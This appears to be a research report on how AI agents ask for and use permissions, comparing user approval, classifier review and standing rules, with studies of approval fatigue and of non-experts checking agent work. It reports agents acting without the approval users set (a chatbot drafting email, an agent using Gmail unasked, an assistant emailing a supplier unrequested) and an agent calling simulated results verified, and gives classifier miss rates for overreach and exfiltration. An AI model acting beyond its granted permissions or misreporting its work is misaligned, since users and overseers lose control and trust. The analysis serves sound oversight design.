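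To measure how good the labels were, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and picked 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, for three people to label independently by hand. They mostly agreed, scoring 0.88 for the type of action, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests the categories are clear enough for people to apply consistently.

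Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to improve the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the human set for 69% of those 100 tools, and its main action label matched for 90%.

The difference between these figures comes from 21 tools for which the model got the main action right but missed a secondary one or added one that didn't belong. Either mistake can be serious in a permission request. For example, if a tool marks an invoice as paid and also emails the supplier a receipt, the label "modify" covers the main action, but a request based on that label would leave out the email.

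Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see what the errors would do in practice. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If a firm banned sending and had connected 50 tools that can send, a 14% failure rate would leave about seven usable. The rate for sending alone could be higher or lower, because the 14% is for all action types combined.

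Asking the user whenever the model was unsure helped only a little. It reduced the share of forbidden tools that got through without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model made most of its errors with high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the proxy's threshold for asking.

The model's labels also weren't always stable. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time.

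The model produced the full human set of labels for 72.5% of all 120 tools, though these included the 20 that Yan had used to refine its instructions. The simpler method of searching each tool's name and description for words such as "delete" did so for 43%. Sorting tools into the broad "read", "write" and "admin" permissions that many sign-in services use did so for 17%.

The test probably exaggerates some of the difficulty, because Yan deliberately chose hard cases and the collection contains more developer and database tools than an office would normally connect. In another respect it was too easy, because Yan did not test names or descriptions written to deceive. The human labellers saw only the same descriptions and never ran the tools, so they couldn't have caught a false description either.

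### Using labels that a model wrote

Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary by themselves. They are still useful as a first draft. A small firm that connects a mailbox, a bank and an accounting program might have a few dozen tools to sort. An administrator could check the model's labels for all of them in an afternoon, starting with the tools labeled read-only, because if that label is wrong, the assistant might change or send something without asking.

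The firm should reuse the checked labels. If a model wrote a new one each time, the label for the same tool might read "update an invoice" on Monday and "update an invoice and notify the supplier" on Tuesday. When a developer changes a tool's description or inputs, the program should go back to asking for permission to use the tool until someone has checked the new label.

Some tools can do so many things that no fixed label is adequate. A tool that runs any command on a computer can list the files in a folder or delete them. Yan's proxy labelled each tool once and did not examine individual calls, so it couldn't distinguish between these actions. A permission request for such a tool has to describe the particular command. If the program can't determine what the command does, it should show a message such as "Run a command whose effects we can't determine", which is a better basis for a decision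 than a confident guess.

To ban an action outright, the firm should remove the ability, as Smith recommends, so that a wrong label makes no difference.

### What commercial agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems, most of them from research papers, that let users influence what an agent may do. Five had no way for users to state a rule and instead used the instruction and other context to predict what the user would allow. This saves effort, but it leaves the user with nothing to read or correct.

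Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent from scratch with a new account. If the agent offered any permissions, they granted one, such as access to a test mailbox or a folder. They then asked the agent to do a task that needed the permission and repeated the task under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried the task again.

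| Agent | What the user could decide | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders, and deletion inside them | Old sessions kept their permissions, and the app had no way to withdraw them |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Yes or no to each action | No way to approve anything in advance |
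| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It used Gmail through its own browser without asking |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Approval by the user or automatic review | Automatic review was off by default, but once on, it covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's case is the best documented. The researchers could see its tool calls in the browser's technical log, where the call that created the draft was marked `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their instruction. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Although a draft does little harm, since nobody receives it, the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to trigger a permission request, and only blocking the tool was certain to stop it.

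When Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning misleadingly suggested that the permission would end when a new task started. The researchers found that a new task did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the app's history and still had it when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were to restrict the app through the operating system or uninstall it.

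The tests were small, and the results for ChatGPT and Codex are from the early summer of 2026, so either product may have changed since. But these problems aren't isolated. Michael and Roesner mention a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang that also found missing or deceptive options for withdrawing permission, and gaps between what users had authorised and what took effect.

### What Anthropic has changed

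Anthropic now documents when a request appears. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as it stood in late November 2026, the result depends on both the setting for the tool and the mode the user has chosen for the task:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Runs | Runs without an automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
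| "Needs approval" | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| "Always ask" | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| "Blocked" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In Auto mode, "Needs approval" can still mean that nobody asks the user. Anthropic is making Auto the default on most plans in its new combined version of chat and Cowork, while Enterprise plans mostly start in Manual. The help page now explains this behaviour, and users can switch to Manual. But someone who sees only "Needs approval" next to "send email" will reasonably expect to be asked. "Check automatically" would be a more accurate label in Auto mode.

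"Always ask" fills the gap that the researchers described, because it gives users a setting that is supposed to produce a request every time. Anthropic suggests it for tools such as one that sends email. With this setting, the employee should have seen a request before the message to the supplier went out. Anthropic is still introducing the option gradually, and lists several limits:

- It doesn't fully work yet in research tasks or in Dispatch, a feature for assigning tasks from elsewhere.
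- It covers one tool. Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.
- If the user later picks "Always allow" for the tool or its group, even on a phone, that choice replaces it.
- A scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

Anthropic also says that Claude "is built to ask", but this doesn't show whether the surrounding program would stop a call if Claude failed to ask. An administrator who relies on the setting should test it.

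The status of the folder permissions is less clear. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that since 6 October, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run on Anthropic's servers and can reach only the folders a user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Closing the app therefore cuts off this access, but only until the user reopens it. Tasks started on a user's computer before that date stay there. Neither this page nor the safety guide explains how to disconnect a folder. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) up to 12 November don't mention the researchers' report, "Always ask" or a way to withdraw folder access, so users can't assume that Anthropic has fixed the problem.

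Deleting an old task should prevent anyone from reopening it with its permissions, but Michael and Roesner do not report testing this. It is safer to follow Anthropic's advice and give Claude a separate working folder that contains nothing sensitive.

### Showing permissions already given

The employee may have answered the request for email access in September, on her phone, while she was setting up the assistant. By December she can't be expected to remember it. A page of current permissions should repeat each one in the words of the original request and add what has happened since:

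> **Send email from your account, to anyone**
>
> You allowed this on 3 September, on your phone.
>
> Last used: today at 09:16, to write to Northgate Supplies
>
> Ends: when you withdraw it
>
> Ask me each time / Withdraw

She might learn of the supplier email from the line about the permission's last use. The line about when the permission ends would show her that the approval given with one tap in September still applies.

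Offering shorter periods also helps. Claude's Chrome extension, for example, lets users choose between "Allow this action", which Anthropic describes as the safest option, and "Always allow actions on this site". Many people will want something in between, such as permission that lasts until the task is finished or covers only messages to one supplier. If the only alternative to being asked every time is "always", a busy person has a strong reason to pick it.

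The page should also list permissions that she didn't grant. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners can authorise some connectors once for everyone, and employees then have them from their first login. Owners can also limit what a connector does, and individual users can't override those limits. Anthropic's example is letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. If the page doesn't show which settings come from the firm, she may waste time on a switch that does nothing, or blame herself for access that somebody else granted.

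### Changing and withdrawing them

Michael and Roesner found that only 6 of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of the six allowed it only between sessions, which is too late if the agent is in the middle of a long task. Two other systems learned rules from users' past answers but didn't let users prevent or reverse that learning.

Withdrawing a permission should take effect at the next tool call. The program has to check permissions before every call, since checking only at the start of a task would miss a change made halfway through. The withdrawal also has to apply to sub-agents and scheduled tasks that rely on the same permission.

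Anthropic's *User terms* promise that users can withdraw access to connected services, such as a mailbox, at any time through the settings. Users can disconnect a service or review its permissions on the connectors page. Removing the assistant from the mail service's own list of connected apps is also sensible, because the mail service will then refuse the assistant's token regardless of the assistant's settings.

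Withdrawing permission doesn't retrieve data the agent has already read. When a Cowork task on Anthropic's servers needs a file from the employee's computer, it fetches a copy. Anthropic says it deletes these copies under its retention rules when she deletes the session. The confirmation message should include this information, for example: "The assistant can no longer open this folder. It copied 4 files, which stay with the task until you delete it."

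An administrator can test whether withdrawing access works by using a harmless folder and a test mailbox. She gives the assistant access, has it complete a small task, withdraws the access and asks for the same task again in a new session. She should then reopen the original session and repeat the request, because Cowork's old permissions survived there. She should also rerun a scheduled task that needs the same access. If any of these attempts succeeds, the permission is still in force, even if the settings no longer list it.

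## Deciding who approves an action: the user, a model or a standing rule

The employee doesn't have to answer every permission request herself. A second model can review the assistant's tool calls and block the ones it classifies as risky, or she can set a standing rule such as "never send email". Some agents combine all three. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's own rules first, then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

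### The case for each arrangement

The best reason to ask the user is that only she knows what she meant. A rule written in September can't reflect that she is now in a dispute with Northgate Supplies and doesn't want to confirm anything in writing. When she is asked, she sees each action before it happens. The administrator gets a record of her answer, but it doesn't show whether she read the question.

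Automatic review suits long tasks that nobody is watching, because a model doesn't get bored. But the user sees little of the review. Claude Code notifies her when its classifier blocks an action, and she can find the action in a list of recent blocks, but she isn't notified when the classifier allows one. If the classifier's reply is unusable, Claude Code refuses the action without notifying her or adding it to the list.

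With a standing rule, the user decides once, when no agent is waiting for her. She and the administrator can both read the rule before the agent acts, and the program applies it the same way each time. A rule is also more reliable than an instruction. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for her review before it publishes anything, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. A drawback is that rules also apply to cases nobody thought of when writing them.

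### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan compared the three arrangements in a study of 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

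The first group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions before the study into those to allow and those to pass to the user. It couldn't refuse any. The third group began by setting a rule for each of Yan's four consequences, such as spending money. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Actions with none of these consequences ran without a request.

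| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The reviewing model spotted all seven cases of overreach and passed them to the user, along with three actions that the tasks required. Participants then approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so the 53.9% measures their judgement, not the model's. If the program had refused all ten actions, it would have blocked all the overreach, but it would also have blocked the three required actions and left the user without a ride to the airport.

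People who received fewer requests weren't stricter about them. People who were asked to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each request. Those with automatic review spent about 12 seconds but blocked slightly less. Yan compared each of these two designs with standing rules but not with each other, so the small difference in blocking may be due to chance.

The standing rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 came back as requests, and participants approved 133 of them. They approved each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups did:

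| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules, if the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
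| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column leaves out everyone who had chosen "never", so the people who remain may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't fully explain the difference, because even if everyone whose rule settled the matter had instead seen a request and refused it, the group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. People who had set rules may have assumed that anything that still reached them was probably fine, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

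Participants also did not always follow the answers they had given before the simulated day about how an assistant should handle examples like these. In the rules group, 56 requests involved overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never commit, and participants approved 24 of them. All three groups still reported feeling about equally in control.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", and suggests that an interface should show people which actions they would have to approve before they choose it. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, but people couldn't have known that in advance.

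The experiment has several weaknesses. No real money or data was at stake, and a session of about 11 minutes can't show what people do after months with an assistant. Yan worked alone and, after assigning people to groups at random, recruited more for the standing-rules group only, because it was too small. The result was similar among the original participants, but only 16 of them had used rules. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The 14.5-point difference between the rules and automatic review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

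The rules were also broad. Someone willing to allow purchases of up to 20 dollars had to choose a single answer for all spending. The results are therefore evidence against asking people to set four broad rules, but much weaker evidence against a rule that names a supplier and an amount.

### Anthropic's figures for automatic review

In the same month, Anthropic reported a far larger gap between people and a model, this time in the model's favour. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans would start with automatic review. As evidence for the change, it reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully.

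Anthropic also paid for a controlled test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

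People who review commands this inattentively add almost nothing as a second check. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product, and it chose what to test. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain how Anthropic selected them, so outsiders can't tell whether the commands resemble the examples it used to develop the classifier. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage their own work, so they might have checked commands less carefully than a developer whose work was at risk.

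The article's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result.

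Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, is more useful for judging the classifier because it reports the misses:

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | The classifier missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside | 1,000 | It missed 5.7% |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | It wrongly blocked 0.4% |

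The 52 real actions are the closest match to overreach. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about 9, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. These figures are for an earlier version of the classifier with an older model, and Anthropic has since strengthened it. Yan also cites an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

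Even at a rate of 0.4%, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. Five in six blocked actions would be harmless, so a user reviewing them might soon start approving them without reading. Anthropic avoids some of these interruptions by having Claude look for a safer route after a block instead of asking the user straight away.

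### What an approval rate can't show

The 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of how well users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 20 approves 98%, but so does one who refuses 20 at random and probably stops none of the bad ones. If only 2% of Claude Code's requests were bad, its users, who refuse 3%, would be refusing too many.

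To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were bad and count how many each reviewer stopped. Anthropic's test with planted commands did this, which makes its 13.6% far stronger evidence than the 97%. The comparison with plans is weaker because a user can reject a plan without thinking it dangerous, if she wants the work done differently.

The same caution applies to the classifier's 89%, because a program that blocks every command would stop 100% of the dangerous ones. For any reviewer, human or automated, a buyer needs to know both the share of bad actions it stops and the share of good actions it stops by mistake.

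Approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them, is still a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that gave too little information to judge. A company can therefore make an agent less safe by adding requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, although Turan did not test the model on people.

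### Why people did better in Yan's study

Yan's participants stopped 40% to 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Fatigue explains only part of the gap, because the testers caught just 17% even early in a session. The two studies also differed in other ways:

- **How common the bad actions were.** In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions were overreach, so people soon met something suspicious. The testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones.
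- **What the requests looked like.** "Read your private messages" is easy to understand. A shell command may not be, even for a professional.
- **What people thought their job was.** Yan told participants to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant. The testers were there for a coding study, in which each request interrupted their work.
- **What counted as a mistake.** Someone who approves $12 travel insurance may simply want it. Nobody wants a clearly dangerous command.

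Because of the last difference, some of the "failures" by Yan's participants were probably sensible choices. Both percentages therefore depend heavily on the situation, and neither is a general measure of how well people supervise agents. The employee at the small firm is closer to Yan's participants, because she would read plain requests about her own company's money. If her assistant also asked her about every email it opened, she would be more like the testers.

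### Which actions should reach a person

A request is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that the person notices, *L* the loss she could not undo, and *k* the cost of interrupting her. The program should ask if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an interruption takes 20 seconds and the employee's time costs 36 euros an hour, so *k* is 0.20 euros. Suppose also that one payment in 200 is wrong, one unrequested email in ten causes an awkward problem worth 20 euros, and one email in 100 is something the assistant shouldn't have read, at a cost of 1 euro. All these values are guesses, but they show how the rule works:

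| Action | Expected benefit if she notices half of mistakes | If she notices 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 640 euros | 1.60 euros | 0.16 euros |
| Send an unrequested email | 1.00 euro | 0.10 euros |
| Read an email | 0.005 euros | 0.0005 euros |

If the user is attentive, the program should ask her to approve the payment and the outgoing email, but not reading. If she notices only 5% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests, even the payment isn't worth asking about. Each unnecessary request takes 20 seconds of her time and also makes her less likely to notice when something is wrong.

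Few firms will estimate these numbers for every tool. In practice, the user should be asked to approve an action if a mistake would be hard or impossible to undo, her instruction and rules leave part of the decision open, and the request gives her enough information to judge the action. If she would always give the same answer, a standing rule is better. A model can review the remaining actions, mainly those that are too varied for a rule but easy to reverse.

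The user should be asked to approve an action only if she can judge it. If the assistant wants to run a command she doesn't understand, asking her mostly makes her responsible for something she couldn't have prevented. The program should instead refuse the command, limit what it can reach, or ask an administrator who understands it.

Several companies have reached similar arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Microsoft told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

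### The 20 calls in the invoice task

Applied to the invoice task, the rule leaves the employee with two requests:

| Tool calls | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 emails read | A standing rule that allows reading in the invoice folder | She would always say yes |
| 4 attachments opened | The same rule, with an automatic scan for hidden instructions | She is unlikely to spot such instructions herself |
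| 3 payments | The employee, in one request | The money may be hard to recover, and she knows whom the firm owes |
| 1 email to a supplier | The employee, in a separate request | She didn't ask for it and can't take it back |

Her request for the payments isn't enough for a model to approve them, because she never named an amount or an account. The assistant took those from the invoices, which the approving model may not see. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't normally receive the contents of files or emails that the agent has read. Anthropic withholds them so that hidden instructions can't influence the classifier, and accepts that it then can't tell where a detail came from. If a fraudster had sent an invoice with a changed account number, a classifier like this would have had nothing to compare the number with. The surrounding program should check each account against the firm's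 list of suppliers and show any mismatch in the approval request.

Putting the payments in one request also helps her notice problems that she couldn't see in any single payment. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in that action. Two payments of 600 euros to the same supplier each look normal, but when she sees them together, she might notice that they are for the same invoice.

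According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time worked from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result, which would be too late for either request.

The firm can reduce the two requests further with narrower rules. If the assistant never needs to write to outsiders, a rule of "never" is enough. If the firm pays the same cleaning company 90 euros every month, a rule could allow that payment to that account and require approval for anything else. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after a user has made the same decision several times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives a reason for caution, because repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish instead of a real preference. The program should therefore show the user the past payments and propose the rule when she isn't in the middle of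 a task.

### Disclosing automatic decisions

An employee who sees no approval requests can't tell whether a rule allowed everything, a model checked each action, or nobody checked at all. She should be able to see which arrangement is in force before she gives the assistant a task. Claude Code shows the current mode in its status bar. It also displays a notice when its default first puts someone in auto mode, but in the terminal the notice appears only once. A model should not take over her approval decisions without her agreement, especially if she has been relying on requests that will stop appearing.

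Each action should then carry a label that shows who allowed it:

> Read 12 emails. Your rule of 3 September allowed this.
>
> Paid Northgate Supplies 640 euros. You approved this at 09:15.
>
> Emailed Northgate Supplies. An automatic check allowed this. Nobody reviewed it.

"Approved" should appear only where a person approved the action. If the third label read "Approved automatically", the employee might assume that she or a colleague had agreed to the email.

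The user should also be able to see which actions were blocked and why. A failed check should have its own label, as in the administrator's log. Claude Code usually gives the agent the name of the rule that the classifier applied, such as "Data Exfiltration". A short, plain version of that, such as "this would send company data outside", would be enough for the user.

Administrators need more than the logs currently give them. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic notes that an event marked `config` doesn't indicate which rule or setting applied. A separate event records each change of mode, but a session that starts in auto mode may have no change to record. An adequate entry would include:

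- the mode in force at the time
- whether a person, a rule or a model decided
- the rule and its version, or the model and its verdict
- whether a person saw a request for this particular call

With these fields, the administrator could find every email that no one saw before it left the firm. She could also read a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed to estimate how many bad ones it missed, and plant a few harmless requests to measure how often people notice a bad one. She should tell staff about these tests and use the results to improve the approval requests, not to rank employees.

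## Showing non-experts what was done

A label such as "Nobody reviewed it" helps the employee only if she sees it. In the invoice task, the label is attached to one of 20 tool calls, or one of about 62 telemetry events. Reading all the events at five seconds each would take her more than five minutes, in which time she might have been able to pay the three invoices herself.

### Why a full log doesn't inform most people

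Besides being long, a log uses names that come from software, so she would learn little from an entry such as `mcp_tool` or `messages_dispatch`. If sub-agents work in parallel, a log sorted by time also mixes their entries together. One might open an attachment while another looks up a supplier's address and a third prepares a payment, and she would have to separate their work before she could follow any of it. Even a software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said of sub-agents' actions and instructions that "you can't really perceive that".

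The hardest part is comparing the actions with the request. The log records the supplier email as a successful tool call, like the other 19, and no field marks it as unrequested, so she has to check each entry against her instruction.

A record can contain evidence of a mistake that no one acts on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents had gone wrong. In 68 of them (72%), the record contradicted the mistake before its effects appeared, but the agents acted on the contradiction in only 7. In one case, an agent checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A person might do better than these agents, but would have to notice that one word in a long transcript.

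### What software practitioners understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behaved, yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. At least 41 respondents, more than a third, must have given both answers.

The two answers can both be true, because someone who knows agents well has good reason to doubt them. But the 73.0% is self-reported, and nobody tested it. In the interviews, where people could answer in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none. One said they understood only the output and "observable things".

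Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Salerno and colleagues recommend making it easier to find important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used.

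If people who work with code stop reading a log because it is too long, someone in accounts who gets the same log will probably stop sooner. The study has no figure for people like her. Its participants were volunteers who all worked in software, many of them probably found through professional contacts and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn. She may even have an advantage, since she knows which invoices are due and whether Northgate Supplies should hear from the firm. But she lacks a record written in terms she can compare with what she knows.

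### Experiments on spotting an agent's mistakes

There is little direct evidence about non-experts. Yan's participants worked outside the software industry, but they judged actions before the agent took them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge finished work, but its participants were employees of a large technology firm who already knew agents. Its three studies each had 12 participants and used an experimental web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

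The first study gave people a lot to look at: the agent's plan, a description of each step, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They ran three tasks at once, and some of the results were wrong:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes

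In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two of them.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct:

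| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | The answer, a short account of the process, and screenshots as evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

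Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests another cause. A flowchart of the invoice task would look reasonable too. It would show the assistant reading the emails, opening the invoices, paying them and telling a supplier, and the last step would seem natural unless the reader remembered that nobody had asked for it.

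In the third study, 12 new participants compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with an improved one, which linked the checklist to the detailed steps. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the improved display. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the improved one.

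With the new display, people who caught a mistake took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The display gave a green tick to every requirement the agent's own record described as met, even if the record was wrong, and the researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

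These percentages are imprecise because there were only 12 participants. The setting probably also helped people, because they could redo the task in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Checking also took a lot of work in *ReUseIt* (2025), where people using a web agent spent about half of the task time looking for its faults and remained unsure what had caused some of them.

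### Before, during or after the task

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes limited visibility as not being able to tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. A plan covers what comes next, a live view covers the present, and a summary covers the past. A checkpoint stops the agent partway so that the user can review its work so far. For the supplier email, the choice of format matters a great deal:

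| Format | What the employee would learn about the email | Could she still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the task | Nothing, unless the assistant already intended to write it | Yes |
| Live view | That the assistant is writing to Northgate, if she is looking at that moment | Only if she reacts immediately |
| Checkpoint before sending | The recipient and the full text | Yes |
| Summary afterwards | That the assistant sent it, and what it said | No |

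For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, occasionally watched it work and reviewed the results. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, so their habits may not be typical even of developers.

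A plan doesn't show where the agent departed from it, but several people treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. They had put effort into it, and a plan is easier to read than code. If the assistant planned to "find the invoices due this week and pay them", the employee could approve that plan and still not expect the email. The surrounding program can make better use of the plan by comparing each action with it and flagging any the plan doesn't mention.

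The developers rarely watched their agents live and instead noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so people might watch longer ones more closely. Watching also depends on luck. In the aquarium task, one participant noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State only because they happened to be looking at the right time. The logged part of the invoice task lasts 2 minutes and 20 seconds, so an employee who stepped away for a few minutes would miss it. A live view needs only a line such as "Paying invoice 2 of 3" and a stop button.

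Checkpoints did better in *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou and colleagues. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks each. The most common fault was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case the list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July. In 5 of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. In three of these they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

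Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When they did check that way, they usually scanned the whole history, stepped through it to find the mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this pattern to choose when the user should check. Each check takes time, but it shortens the stretch that the user must search and the agent must redo if something is wrong. The model estimates how likely each step is to succeed, then works backwards from the last step to choose the checkpoints likely to minimize the total time spent checking, searching and redoing work.

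The method matters more for long tasks because small risks add up. Suppose the invoice assistant handles each email and attachment correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it handles all 16 correctly is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, so roughly one time in seven it would start paying invoices after making at least one mistake.

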